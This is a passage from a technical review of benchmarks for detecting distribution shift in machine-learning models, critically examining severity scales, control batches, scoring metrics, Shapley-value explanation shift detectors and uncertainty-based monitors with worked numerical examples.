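Cheng and colleagues find that performance loss grows roughly linearly with the importance of the missing features. This relation holds for removal but not for shifts in general. In the three-feature test, replacing $X_2$ with its average raises the mean squared error from 0.12 to 0.22, because the model loses useful information. Moving $X_2$ by five standard deviations does no harm when the outcomes change accordingly. A monitor that weights features by importance would do well on a removal benchmark but could still raise many false alarms on harmless shifts of important features.

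Results at the upper end of the severity scale also need careful interpretation. On the binary classification datasets, the accuracy of LightGBM, a popular package for decision trees, fell by 6.5% with a fifth of the features missing and by 35.3% with all of them missing. For TabLLM, a language model adapted to tables, the losses were 2.2% and 8.0%. When every feature is missing, all rows are identical, so a model has to give every row the same answer. With all the data, TabLLM was therefore only about 9% more accurate than a constant answer. Some of its apparent robustness must come from having little accuracy to lose.

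### Severity has no common unit

Benchmarks measure severity in standard deviations, in the share of rows or features affected, or on a corruption scale from 1 to 5. Equal numbers on these scales don't imply equal harm. "Half severity" can mean altering half of the rows fully or altering every row by half as much, and Lamaakal and colleagues use both in the same paper. In the three-feature test, moving half of the rows by 5 standard deviations along $X_1$ raises the mean squared error by 3.6, while moving all of them by 2.5 raises it by 0.64, even though the average of $X_1$ is the same in both cases.

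Their concept operator keeps each image but changes its class label according to a fixed permutation, drawn at random from all those that move at least two classes. The probability of applying this change to an image sets the severity. At the maximum severity of 1 on CIFAR-10, a previously perfect model is wrong on a fifth of the images if the permutation swaps two classes, and on every image if it moves all ten.

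The severity can also vary over time. Lamaakal and colleagues use a sudden step, a gradual S-shaped rise, and a wave that returns to normal again and again. With $t_0$ as the official start of the shift and $\rho$ as its speed, the gradual version is

$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\rho(t-t_0)}}.$$

For some datasets, the corruption level is $5\alpha_t$ rounded up to a whole number. The S-curve never reaches zero, so by these formulas every image has at least level-1 corruption long before $t_0$, and level 3 at $t_0$. If a monitor correctly detected this early corruption, the detection would count as a false alarm. However, the paper also describes an unaltered segment before the shift, so the code may differ from these formulas.

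Pullu and colleagues have a scale with a clearer meaning. Besides rerunning *Failing Loudly*, they built a benchmark from 137.5 million rows of product-recommendation data at Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They invented a label that is positive when a collection of products looks similar to a given item, then gradually replaced it with a rule based on similar text. The two rules disagree on a share $\delta = 0.572$ of the rows. If a share $\phi$ of rows is open to the new rule, and the new rule applies there with strength $\sigma$, then at full drift the expected share of changed labels is

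$$\sigma\,\phi\,\delta.$$

The strong setting ($\sigma = 0.75$, $\phi = 0.6$) changes 26% of labels, while the weak setting ($\sigma = 0.25$, $\phi = 0.1$) changes 1.4%.

The operator leaves every input unchanged, but a monitor can detect it without measuring how inputs relate to labels. The visual rule marks 22% of rows as positive and the textual rule marks 45%. At full drift in the strong setting, the share of positives rises from 22% to about 32%, which a monitor could detect by counting labels. Pullu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can detect this change. Two rules with the same share of positives would have given a better test of concept shift.

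### Who decides that a shift is harmful?

How a shift is labelled depends largely on the designer's purpose. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) test whether a batch of images includes any that an attacker has altered. They note that their method responds to many kinds of distribution differences, so harmless shifts may also trigger it. They count a shift as harmless if it involves no attack, regardless of its effect on accuracy.

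CIFAR-10.1 is a set of newly collected photographs in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. Nobody has tampered with its images, so an attack detector that flags them has raised a false alarm. For someone who monitors accuracy, the set is harmful, and an alarm correct, if the classifier's accuracy on it drops by more than the tolerance. One benchmark can therefore use these images as a harmless control while another uses them as a harmful shift, and the same alarm rate would count as a false-alarm rate in the first and a detection rate in the second.

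Studies that use accuracy as the standard set different thresholds. Podkopaev and Ramdas compare the new risk with the old one. Lamaakal and colleagues set a fixed limit on the error rate, which is 20% in their main experiments. Under that limit, a model whose error rises from 5% to 19% is safe even though its errors have almost quadrupled, but a model whose error rises from 19.5% to 20.5% is not.

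Averages can hide harm to a small group. One of Lamaakal and colleagues' operators corrupts only 10% of the images. If accuracy on those images falls by 30 points, overall accuracy falls by 3, and the shift would count as harmless under a 5-point tolerance. They therefore also report accuracy for the worst-off group.

The amount of labelled data also affects which shifts can be labelled harmful. *When to Trust a PFN* sorts its datasets into harmful and benign using a criterion based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured accuracy is likely to be from the true one. At 95% confidence, the one-sided margin is 8.7 percentage points with 200 labelled rows and 2.7 with 2,000. If the original accuracy is known exactly, a measured drop of 5 points is therefore enough to establish harm with 2,000 rows but not with 200. Labelling every unproven case "harmless" will put some harmful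 shifts among the controls.

### Unshifted controls

On the Trendyol data, the feature-by-feature KS test detected 100% of the injected shifts, but it also raised an alarm on 100% of the control batches, which had no injected shift. Without these control batches, the test would have looked perfect, although it was the worst monitor in the study. Two columns contained identification numbers, and the sampling procedure took different ranges of them for the reference data and the new batches. The resulting difference was about three times as large as the one from the injected labels.

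The control data can itself contain a shift. One of the 29 batches before the injected drift held unusual collections, with an average size 19% above normal. Its MMD statistic was about 20 times the average for all 29. Pullu and colleagues included this batch when they set the alarm threshold for their fast version of MMD, and they acknowledge that it dominates the result. Calculated from their published mean and standard deviation, the threshold is about 50 times the typical value of the other 28 batches.

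This one batch makes the results in the weak setting hard to interpret. The fast MMD detected none of the weak shifts, and its correlation with their severity was between −0.08 and −0.09. But in the sudden-drift scenario, a statistic that was flat except for one spike in that batch would have a correlation of about −0.12. The negative figures come from the spike, and they are almost no evidence of whether the statistic rose slightly when the drift began. Pullu and colleagues reasonably treat the weak setting as a point of failure for this set-up, but a cleaner control might have changed where that point falls.

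### What the scores reward

Operators care about how many shifts a monitor catches for a given number of needless alarms, which is what the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate measures. It requires a threshold that produces the stated false-alarm rate. In the strong Trendyol setting, the fast MMD caught 80.4% of the shifted batches with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. Sliced Wasserstein distance, which averages the distance between two samples along random directions, caught 82.7%, but its false-alarm rate was about 10%, so the two detection rates are not directly comparable. On unshifted images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the same Wasserstein threshold raised false alarms in 50% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the sample size.

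AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks shifted batches above unshifted ones, averaged over all thresholds. This avoids the choice of threshold, but monitors with the same AUROC can differ greatly at the low false-alarm rates that matter in practice. For example, two monitors can both have an AUROC of 0.75, yet at a false-alarm rate of 5% one catches 52% of shifts and the other 24%. The first scores half of the shifts above every unshifted batch and cannot distinguish the rest from unshifted data. The second gives shifted batches slightly higher scores on average, with scores for shifted and unshifted batches following normal distributions of equal width.

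Correlation with severity is high when a monitor's output grows in step with the shift. In the strong setting, it was 0.94 for the fast MMD and 0.82 for the Wasserstein distance. Like AUROC, this score ignores the threshold, so a monitor can have a perfect correlation and still raise an alarm on every batch. The score also depends on how severity is defined. The Trendyol benchmark contains no trained prediction model, so its severity scale, the share of changed labels, cannot measure harm to a model. If severity is the distance a feature moves, the score penalises a monitor for correctly ignoring a large harmless shift.

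Tests on data streams often also measure detection delay, the number of steps between the start of the shift and the first alarm after it. Used alone, this measure favors monitors that raise too many alarms, because a monitor that raises one at every step has a delay of zero.

### Harmless shifts as large as the harmful ones

Suppose a benchmark based on the three-feature test has a harmful shift that moves $X_1$ by five standard deviations and a harmless shift that moves $X_2$ by half a standard deviation. The KS statistic on the moved feature is 0.99 for the harmful shift and 0.20 for the harmless one. Any threshold between these values separates the two shifts, so the KS statistic has an AUROC of 1 for detecting harm, although it contains no information about the model or its errors. If the harmless shift is also five standard deviations, the AUROC drops to 0.5.

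Even when the shifts in $X_1$ and $X_2$ change the inputs by the same amount, the shift in $X_1$ changes the average prediction twice as much, so a monitor of the predictions could still tell them apart by size. Moving $X_2$ by ten standard deviations would make the changes in the average prediction equal and remain harmless, but then the input change would be twice as large. No single shift of $X_2$ matches on both measures, so a benchmark needs several harmless shifts, some matched on the inputs and some on the predictions, to rule out both explanations for a good score. *When to Trust a PFN* claims that its signal follows the harm of a shift and not its magnitude, and testing that claim requires both kinds of control.

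The most closely matched pair has identical inputs, with the same shift in $X_2$. The shift is harmless when the outcomes are recomputed and harmful when the old outcomes are kept. A monitor without labels receives the same rows and predictions in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them better than chance.

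## Do explanation-based detectors ignore features the model does not use?

A KS test on the inputs raises an alarm when the bank changes its codes for card colour, a feature the model never uses. Explanation-based detectors should avoid this false alarm, because an unused feature has a Shapley value of zero before and after the shift. Mougan and colleagues built the Explanation Shift Detector on this idea. The January 2025 version of their paper tests it on synthetic data and US census data.

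### How the detector works

1. Train the model on the training data and leave it fixed.
2. Compute the Shapley values of every row in a validation set, which comes from the same distribution as the training data but played no part in training.
3. Compute the Shapley values of every new row.
4. Run a classifier two-sample test on the two sets of Shapley values, with half of the rows for training and half for measuring the AUROC.
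5. If the AUROC is clearly above 0.5, read the classifier's coefficients to see which features' Shapley values changed.

Suppose the bank's features are independent and the average age rises by 10 years, which is one standard deviation. The average Shapley value of age falls by 0.02, and the detector can reach an AUROC of 0.76. New codes for card colour do not change any Shapley values, so the AUROC stays at 0.5.

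Because of the efficiency property, the Shapley values determine the prediction, so any shift in the distribution of the predictions implies a shift in the joint distribution of the Shapley values.

This guarantee covers the Shapley values taken together, and a particular detector can still miss the change. Mougan Navarro gives an example in a chapter on fairness, with the model $f = X_1 - X_2$ and two features that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. To adapt it to monitoring, suppose the features are independent in the old data and always equal in the new data. Each Shapley value is still +0.5 half of the time and −0.5 the other half, so a KS test on either one finds no change. A logistic regression on both also has an AUROC of 0.5, because any weighted sum of the two is symmetric around zero in both datasets. But the predictions, which ranged from −1 to 1 in the old data, are all zero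 in the new data, and a KS test on them finds a gap of 0.25. A classifier that considered combinations of the two Shapley values could reach an AUROC of 0.75.

### Three tests with known answers

In their first synthetic tests, Mougan and colleagues drew 50,000 old rows and 50,000 new ones and used KS tests to compare them. They called two distributions distinct if the p-value was below 0.05.

| Change in the new data | Outcome | Inputs | Predictions | Shapley values |
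|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of $X_1$ and $X_2$ rises from 0 to 0.2 | $X_1X_2$ + noise | not distinct (p = 0.33 and 0.60) | not reported | distinct (p below $10^{-147}$) |
| Unused feature $X_3$ rises by 1 | $X_1X_2$ + noise | distinct | not distinct | not distinct |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ swap ranges | $X_1+X_2$ | not reported | not distinct | distinct |

The Shapley values changed in the two cases where the model's behaviour changed and stayed the same in the case where it didn't. None of the three shifts harms a model that has learned the rule exactly, so these tests measure only whether the detector follows the model's behaviour.

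The first result is less impressive than its p-values suggest. As with the shuffled debt column, a KS test on one input at a time had nothing to find. The natural comparison is with the predictions, which the paper omits for this case. Both features average zero, so knowing one of them doesn't change the expected product. Whichever feature comes second accounts for the whole prediction, and averaging over the two orders gives

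$$S_1 = S_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}X_1X_2.$$

For an exact model, each Shapley value is therefore half of the prediction, and a KS test on the predictions would give the same p-value. (This calculation and the others below for exact models follow from the set-up and do not appear in the paper.)

The large sample size is also a major reason the p-values are so small. The share of negative products falls from 50% to 43.6%, so the largest gap between the curves should be about 0.064. The reported p-values correspond to a gap of about 0.083, so the fitted model differs somewhat from the exact one. With 500 rows in each sample, the gap must reach 0.086 to be significant at the 5% level in a KS test, so the test would often miss this shift.

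In the third test, $X_1$ runs from 0 to 1 and $X_2$ from 1 to 2 in the training data, and the new data swap the two ranges. The distribution of $X_1 + X_2$ stays the same, so the distribution of a linear model's predictions does too. The Shapley value of $X_1$ ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 on the training data and from 0.5 to 1.5 on the new data.

Mougan and colleagues say this group of tests uses gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, but the third result can't come from such a model. Trees predict a constant outside the training range, so they would treat both features as roughly 1 in every new row and predict about 2. The old predictions run from 1 to 3, so a KS test on the predictions would find a gap of about 0.5. They probably used a linear model here. The shift is harmless for a linear model but would raise the mean squared error of trees by about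 0.17. The Shapley values separate old rows from new ones almost perfectly with either model.

### Features with almost no weight

Fitted models rarely ignore a useless feature completely. In the three-feature test, the unused feature $X_3$ has a coefficient of about 0.01 by chance, so its Shapley value is about $0.01\,(x_3 - 1)$, which is tiny but not zero.

The KS test ignores scale. If an analyst multiplies two samples by the same number, the largest gap between their cumulative curves doesn't change. Moving $X_3$ by one standard deviation therefore produces a KS distance of 0.38 on its Shapley value, exactly as it does on $X_3$ itself. After the five-deviation shift from the earlier test, the results are as follows:

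| Shifted feature | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ (unused) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful? | yes | no | no |
| KS statistic on the input | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| KS statistic on its Shapley value | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| KS statistic on the predictions | 0.97 | 0.74 | about 0.01 |
| Average change in its Shapley value | 3.16 | 1.58 | about 0.02 |

A KS test on the Shapley values raises the same three alarms as one on the inputs. Here the predictions better indicate whether the model uses a feature.

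The full detector has the same problem, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Mougan and colleagues used the default settings of the software package scikit-learn, whose logistic regression penalises large coefficients. By a rough calculation with 10,000 old and 10,000 new rows, this penalty shrinks the detector's coefficient on $X_3$ but hardly changes the ranking of the rows, so the AUROC is still close to 1 despite the feature's tiny Shapley values.

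For a linear model with independent features, each Shapley value is a rescaled input. A linear detector trained on explanations therefore works nearly the same way as one trained on the inputs, except that it leaves out features whose coefficient is exactly zero.

Trees can ignore a feature completely if none of their splits use it. However, boosted trees usually make a few splits on noise by chance, and with 50,000 rows in each sample, a KS gap below 0.01 is enough to trigger an alarm. It is therefore a little surprising that the second synthetic test found no difference. The paper gives no p-values for this test and does not specify whether the comparison included the Shapley value of $X_3$ on its own.

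An analyst can avoid the problem by using a distance measured in the units of the prediction. Mougan and colleagues define explanation shift for any statistical distance, so this fits their definition. One option is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which values must move to turn one sample into the other. The last row of the table gives this distance for the three-feature test. The bank could ignore any change that moves a feature's average contribution by less than perhaps a tenth of a percentage point of risk. This would remove the alarm for $X_3$ but keep the one for $X_2$, although the change in $X_2$ is also harmless.

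An experiment on census data gives better evidence that the detector depends on the model. Mougan and colleagues kept the shift the same and varied the depth of the model's trees, so an input monitor would have given the same result for every model. Trees of depth 1 or 2 showed no explanation shift, while deeper trees showed more. A depth-1 tree uses a single feature, so most changes in the population can't affect its predictions.

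### The severity sweep

The next synthetic experiment varies the severity of the shift. The outcome is $X_1X_2 + X_3$. The features $X_1$ and $X_2$ are uncorrelated in the training data, and their correlation $\rho$ rises from 0 to 1 in the new data. Mougan and colleagues scored each monitor by the correlation between its output and $\rho$.

The Explanation Shift Detector scored 0.99. The Wasserstein distance between old and new predictions scored 0.97, and a classifier two-sample test on the predictions scored 0.96. On the inputs, the same kind of classifier test scored only 0.18, and the KS test scored 0.01.

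The input classifier's low score is due more to the classifier than to the inputs. The detector in this experiment is a logistic regression, and the input classifier appears to be one too. A logistic regression scores each row by a weighted sum of its features. All three features are normal with a mean of zero, so any such sum is symmetric around zero for every value of $\rho$. A random new row therefore scores higher than a random old one half of the time, and the AUROC stays at 0.5. Random noise around that value can easily have a correlation of 0.18 with $\rho$. In their own conceptual comparison of the methods, Mougan and colleagues say the input classifier can detect this type of shift.

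For an exact model at $\rho = 1$, the best AUROC for each version is:

| Data given to a logistic regression | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The three inputs | 0.50 |
| The prediction | 0.67 |
| The Shapley values | 0.77 |
| The inputs and $X_1X_2$ | 0.77 |
| The inputs, $X_1X_2$ and the squares of $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 1.00 |

Explanations have an advantage over predictions because the prediction mixes the product, which shifts, with $X_3$, which doesn't, and the Shapley values separate them. But their advantage over the inputs comes from giving a linear classifier the one column it needed, the product. An analyst who adds that column by hand gets the same result, and one who also adds the squares does better, because at $\rho = 1$ the two features in the product are always equal in the new data.

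The choice of outcome also matters. If the outcome is $X_1 + X_2$ instead, the explanation detector would be one of the worst of these monitors. Each feature's Shapley value is then the feature minus its mean, and by the same symmetry, a logistic regression on these values has an AUROC of 0.5 at every $\rho$. The predictions, however, spread out as the correlation rises, and their KS statistic is 0.083 at $\rho = 1$, which is easy to detect with 50,000 rows.

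### Two kinds of Shapley value

To compute a Shapley value, the software averages the model's output over the values of features it hasn't revealed. The interventional version draws these values independently of the revealed features, while the observational version draws them from rows that resemble the explained row on the revealed features. The two versions agree when features are independent, as in the training data of all the synthetic tests above, but real features are usually correlated.

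Suppose the bank's model uses only age. The form also records years at the current address, which the model ignores. Both features are normally distributed, and their correlation is 0.6. Let $z_A$ be age and $z_R$ be years at the current address, each measured in standard deviations from its mean. The predicted risk is $0.10 - 0.02\,z_A$.

| Shapley value | Age | Years at address (unused) |
|---|---|---|
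| Interventional | $-0.02\,z_A$ | 0 |
| Observational | $-0.02\,z_A + 0.006\,z_R$ | $-0.006\,z_R$ |

The observational version gives years at address some credit because it helps to predict the applicant's age. Suppose a software error adds one standard deviation to everyone's years at address. The predictions and the interventional values stay the same. The observational values shift for both features, with a KS distance of 0.38 for years at address and 0.14 for age, although nobody's age has changed. A detector that uses observational values can therefore raise an alarm about a feature the model doesn't use.

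In a 2023 version of the paper, Mougan and colleagues state that they used observational estimates. For trees they used path-dependent TreeSHAP, which approximates the averages by following the splits in the trees. A feature that appears in no split still gets a value of zero, so this method avoids the problem in the example. Their version for linear models accounts for correlations between features and can give a nonzero value to a feature the model does not use.

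One of the paper's mathematical arguments also depends on the treatment of correlations. Mougan and colleagues show that when two independent features become correlated, the Shapley values of a linear model change even though each feature's own distribution doesn't. They compute the averages from the new data. For a model that weights two standardised features equally, this raises the standard deviation of each Shapley value by about 8% when the correlation reaches 0.2. If the software instead keeps using averages from the training data, as path-dependent TreeSHAP does, the distribution of each Shapley value doesn't change at all, so the argument doesn't apply to a monitor whose explanation method stays fixed.

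Mougan and colleagues compared interventional and observational values on four census tasks, using a linear model and a linear detector, and found almost no difference. On the income task, the AUROC was 0.736438 with interventional values and 0.736439 with observational ones. This result is expected even if the choice matters in other settings, because for a linear model both versions are linear combinations of the same features, so a linear detector can usually recover the same ranking from either.

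The detector's coefficients should differ between the two versions, because correlated features share credit in only one of them. But the published coefficients also agree almost exactly, except that the one for working hours has opposite signs in the two columns, probably by mistake. The two software settings may have produced nearly the same Shapley values, in which case the comparison provides little evidence about correlated features.

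### Unseen groups in census data

To test on real records, Mougan and colleagues trained an income model only on white respondents. They then added a growing share of respondents from another ethnic group to the new data. Ethnicity was not among the model's features. They again scored each monitor by its correlation with severity, here the share of respondents from the new group.

| Monitor | Synthetic sweep | Census, boosted trees | Census, logistic regression |
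|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation Shift Detector | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Wasserstein distance, predictions | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Classifier, predictions | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| KS, predictions | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Order of feature importance | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Uncertainty | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Classifier, inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| KS, inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The KS test on the inputs goes from last place to first, and the input classifier rises from 0.18 to 0.95. This is probably because people in the new group differ from the training population on individual features, such as education or occupation, and both methods can detect these differences. The synthetic sweep changed only a correlation, which neither method could detect. Its ranking should therefore guide the choice of a monitor only if the analyst expects mainly correlation shifts.

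Mougan and colleagues claim in their discussion that explanation shift detects input shifts better than the best baselines. They then call its difference from the input KS test statistically insignificant, and the table supports only this second claim.

High scores are also nearly automatic in this test. If a share $\phi$ of the new rows comes from the unseen group and the rest resemble the training data, the KS distance on any one quantity is $\phi$ times what it would be if all the new rows came from that group, as with the partly altered image sets in the rerun of *Failing Loudly*. The Wasserstein distance scales the same way. Apart from sampling noise, both correlate perfectly with $\phi$, whether computed on inputs, predictions or Shapley values. A score of 0.98 or 0.99 therefore shows only that the monitor responds to the group.

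The size of the detector's response depends on the type of classifier. Mougan and colleagues repeated the unseen-group experiment on a related census dataset with many combinations of model and detector. Some of the AUROC values were:

| Detector | Boosted-tree model | Logistic model | Decision-tree model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.583 | 0.619 | 0.522 |
| Logistic regression | 0.605 | 0.609 | 0.551 |
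| Decision tree | 0.546 | 0.560 | 0.520 |

For the boosted-tree model, a logistic detector gives an AUROC of 0.605 and a decision tree gives 0.546 on the same shift. A fixed alarm threshold of 0.58 would catch the shift only with the logistic detector. A significance test doesn't solve this problem, because with 25,000 held-out rows on each side, even an AUROC of 0.505 is significant at the 5% level. The analyst needs a baseline for each detector. In a separate experiment that trained on Californians in 2014 and monitored other states in 2018, Mougan and colleagues got such a baseline by running the detector on held-out Californian rows. California in 2018 came closest to the baseline, and Puerto Rico was the furthest from it on the income task.

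### From model behaviour to errors

None of these census scores depends on whether the model's errors increased. In a 2022 workshop version, Mougan and colleagues concluded that explanation shift can be a better indicator of falling predictive performance than measures of distribution shift. But in the 2025 paper, they state that the method cannot predict such a fall, because it uses no labels and cannot detect concept shift.

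Timing is a related problem. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) reviews earlier work on explanation-based alarms and reports that no study examined whether the alarm comes before the model fails, or by how much. In the bank's case, even an otherwise perfect explanation alarm is of little use if it comes after the first missed payments.

*FMMO* (2026) is more critical of Shapley values as a drift signal. In one experiment, TreeSHAP's lists of the most important features barely changed under covariate drift, while a separate multivariate detector detected the drift. The paper concludes that TreeSHAP may not be suitable as the only way to identify covariate drift.

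However, that experiment ranks the features, which discards most of the information in the Shapley values. Mougan and colleagues give an example with two normally distributed features, the outcome $X_1^2X_2$, and a shift that raises both means from 1 to 2. With 50,000 rows in each sample, the shift changed the distributions of the Shapley values but not the order of the two features' average contributions.

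## Does a model's uncertainty rise when its errors do?

Uncertainty methods are meant to track a model's errors more closely than explanations do. They estimate how wrong each prediction could be before the true outcome is known. If this estimate rose whenever the errors did, the bank could monitor it during the year it waits for defaults. For an alarm, it's enough that the estimate rises and falls with the errors. Someone who relies on the individual prediction intervals also needs them to be wide enough.

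### Where the uncertainty comes from

Many methods make several predictions for the same case and measure how much the predictions differ. The bootstrap refits the model on resampled training data. A deep ensemble trains several neural networks, often five, on the same data from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout uses one network and predicts perhaps 100 times, randomly switching off some of the network's units each time.

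In ensembles and dropout, each of the $M$ networks or passes often outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$ for the outcome. The total variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sigma_m^2,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. The first term is the disagreement between the predictions, which statisticians call epistemic uncertainty. The second is the noise that the model expects in the outcome itself, or aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose two networks predict that a borrower will still owe €4,000 and €6,000 after a year, each with a standard deviation of €1,000. The disagreement adds another €1,000, and the total standard deviation is about €1,400.

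Whether the disagreement grows away from the training data depends on the model. Refitted straight lines have slightly different slopes, so their predictions spread apart with distance. But they share any bias, so in the three-feature test their predictions were close together and all 2.5 too low.

Each refitted tree predicts a constant beyond its last split. Suppose the outcome equals $X$, and $X$ runs from 0 to 1 in the training data. At $X=5$, every tree predicts about 1 and is off by about 4. Each tree makes the same prediction at $X=50$, so its error grows to about 49 while the disagreement among the trees stays the same.

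Dropout depends on the network's weights. In the simplest case, it acts on the inputs of a linear model, switches off each one with probability $p$, and scales up the rest to keep the average prediction the same. If the inputs are centred on their training means, the variance of the predictions is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2x_j^2.$$

A feature with zero weight adds nothing to this, so dropout avoids the bootstrap's false alarm for unused features, but not the one for harmless shifts in used features. With $p=0.2$ in the three-feature test, moving $X_2$ by five standard deviations raises the typical spread from 0.35 to 0.87, although the errors stay the same. Moving $X_1$ raises it to 1.62, while the root-mean-square error rises from 0.35 to 2.71. Real networks usually apply dropout to hidden units, where the effect is harder to predict.

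In classification, disagreement between refitted models can even shrink as cases get farther from the decision boundary. For example, three refitted logistic models with slopes of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 predict probabilities from 69% to 77% at a distance of 1 from the boundary, but all three predict more than 99.9% at a distance of 10. A case far from the training data can therefore get a confident and unanimous prediction. *Trust Issues* (2020) concluded that uncertainty estimates do not reliably detect unfamiliar cases in medical tabular data.

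### Sorting real data to create a shift

Mougan and Nielsen test their uncertainty method, Doubt, on real datasets. Moving a feature by hand could make the true labels wrong, so they sort the rows by one numerical feature, cut them into three equal parts, train the model on the middle third and evaluate it on all the rows. Each row keeps its real outcome. They do this for every feature in eight regression datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection, with between 517 and 45,730 rows per dataset.

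A window of fifty rows then slides along the sorted data, and each window gives a value from the monitor and a squared error from the model. Mougan and Nielsen score the match by the average gap between the two standardised series, as in the three-feature test, so lower is better. If the gaps are normally distributed, a score of $s$ corresponds roughly to a correlation of $1-\pi s^2/4$, and two unrelated series would score about 1.13.

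| Model | Doubt | KS on the inputs | Datasets on which Doubt did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.71 | 0.81 | 6 of 8 |
| Poisson regression | 0.79 | 0.94 | 7 of 8 |
| Decision tree | 0.49 | 0.52 | 5 of 8 |
| Random forest | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0 of 8 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.58 | 0.61 | 4 of 8 |
| Neural network | 0.68 | 0.72 | 6 of 8 |

For gradient boosting, the scores correspond to correlations of about 0.74 for Doubt and 0.71 for KS. This gap is much smaller than the variation in scores between datasets, which have standard deviations of 0.23 and 0.19. A paired comparison is fairer because both methods ran on the same datasets, but it still shows little advantage for Doubt, with an average difference of 0.03 and a standard error of 0.11.

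Even Doubt's small lead may come from a mistake. On the Parkinsons and Power Plant datasets, KS scores 0.90 with gradient boosting but 0.41 with random forests. The KS statistic on the inputs is the same for every model, and two kinds of tree ensemble should make similar errors outside the training range, so the 0.90s look suspect. If they were replaced with 0.41, the KS average would be 0.49, which is better than Doubt's.

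With random forests, KS did better than Doubt on all eight datasets, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the methods were equally good. Mougan and Nielsen nevertheless call the two "on par", and the spreads of 0.18 and 0.12 do overlap. Doubt does much worse on forests than on single trees. This may be because a random forest already averages many trees fitted to resampled data, so refitted forests disagree less than refitted single trees, and a larger share of the remaining disagreement is probably due to chance.

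The design of the test also favours KS. In a large dataset, fifty adjacent rows cover only a tiny range of the sorted feature, so the KS statistic on that feature is about 0.5 when the window is in the centre of the training third. It rises to 1 at the edges of that third and stays there however far out the window moves. A random forest's error curve has roughly the same shape, partly because the forest was fitted to the middle third, which makes its errors there artificially small. A monitor in use never receives the training rows again, so this part of the match is little evidence of the monitor's value to a bank.

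Standardising the scores removes all information about the size of the uncertainty. If one method's intervals were a tenth as wide as another's at every point, both would get the same score. Mougan and Nielsen checked the size, but only on random splits without a shift. On those splits, Doubt's actual coverage differed from the stated coverage by an average of 3.9 percentage points for linear regression, 4.9 for gradient boosting and 5.1 for decision trees. An operator couldn't copy the standardisation, because it uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole series, including future windows.

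### Calibration at graded severities

The practice of testing uncertainty at increasing severities goes back to Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They applied 16 types of distortion at five intensities to CIFAR-10 and to ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, and measured calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. The expected calibration error sorts $n$ predictions into buckets $B_s$ by confidence and computes

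$$\text{ECE}=\sum_s\frac{|B_s|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_s)-\text{conf}(B_s)\bigr|.$$

If a classifier averages 90% confidence in one bucket but is right 70% of the time there, that bucket contributes a gap of 0.2, weighted by its share of the predictions.

Ovadia and colleagues found that good calibration on ordinary test data doesn't guarantee it after a shift. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained network's confidence with a single number chosen on validation data, worked well under mild shifts but poorly under severe ones. Ensembles of ten networks did best under severe shifts, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't produce the same gain, so the ensembles' advantage can't come from size alone.

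In a smaller test on MNIST, most methods were highly confident about images from a different dataset. The calculation with three logistic models shows how this can happen.

A weakness of the ECE for monitoring is that a classifier can be perfectly calibrated by predicting the overall class frequencies for every case, even though its confidence then never changes with its inputs.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) revisited the question with newer methods, including classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models. Methods designed for shift did not always improve much on simpler corrections applied after training. Improving calibration under shift often worsened it on unshifted data. The most robust corrections were fitted using a small number of images unrelated to the task, which suggests that exposure to unfamiliar inputs helps even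 when they don't resemble the eventual shift.

In *Explainability of Predictive Uncertainty Models Under Drift in the Telecom Domain*, Walchatwar, Hata and Kattepur (2026) tested regression models under shifts of different sizes. They used data from communication between vehicles and roadside infrastructure, altering four measures of radio signal strength and quality by 5% to 50% and leaving the other inputs unchanged. They compared a dropout network with an ensemble of five networks of the same architecture, before and after a correction that aligns predicted variances with observed squared errors.

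Their measure is the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE). Calculating it usually means sorting the predictions into bins by predicted variance, taking the gap between the predicted and actual root-mean-square error in each bin, and dividing that gap by the predicted error.

| ENCE | No drift | 10% drift | 25% drift | 50% drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.847 | 0.912 | 1.034 | 1.256 |
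| Dropout, corrected | 0.142 | 0.158 | 0.171 | 0.203 |
| Ensemble | 0.195 | 0.199 | 0.193 | 0.208 |
| Ensemble, corrected | 0.074 | 0.069 | 0.070 | 0.067 |

The dropout network's uncertainty rose with the drift, according to the paper's abstract, but the table implies that its errors rose faster. A bin where the network overestimates its errors can contribute at most 1 to the ENCE, so a value of 1.256 requires some bins where the errors are more than twice as large as predicted. If the network underestimated its errors in every bin, the average ratio of actual to predicted error rose from 1.85 to 2.26. An alarm could still work with such an estimate, but the intervals would be much too narrow, even without drift.

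The abstract describes the ensemble as "more stable but less adaptive", but the ensemble may have had little to adapt to. Its ENCE hardly changed, so its predicted and actual errors must have stayed in roughly the same proportion. If its uncertainty was also stable, its errors can't have grown much. Walchatwar and colleagues conclude that calibration degrades under drift, but the ensemble's calibration improves slightly in their corrected figures.

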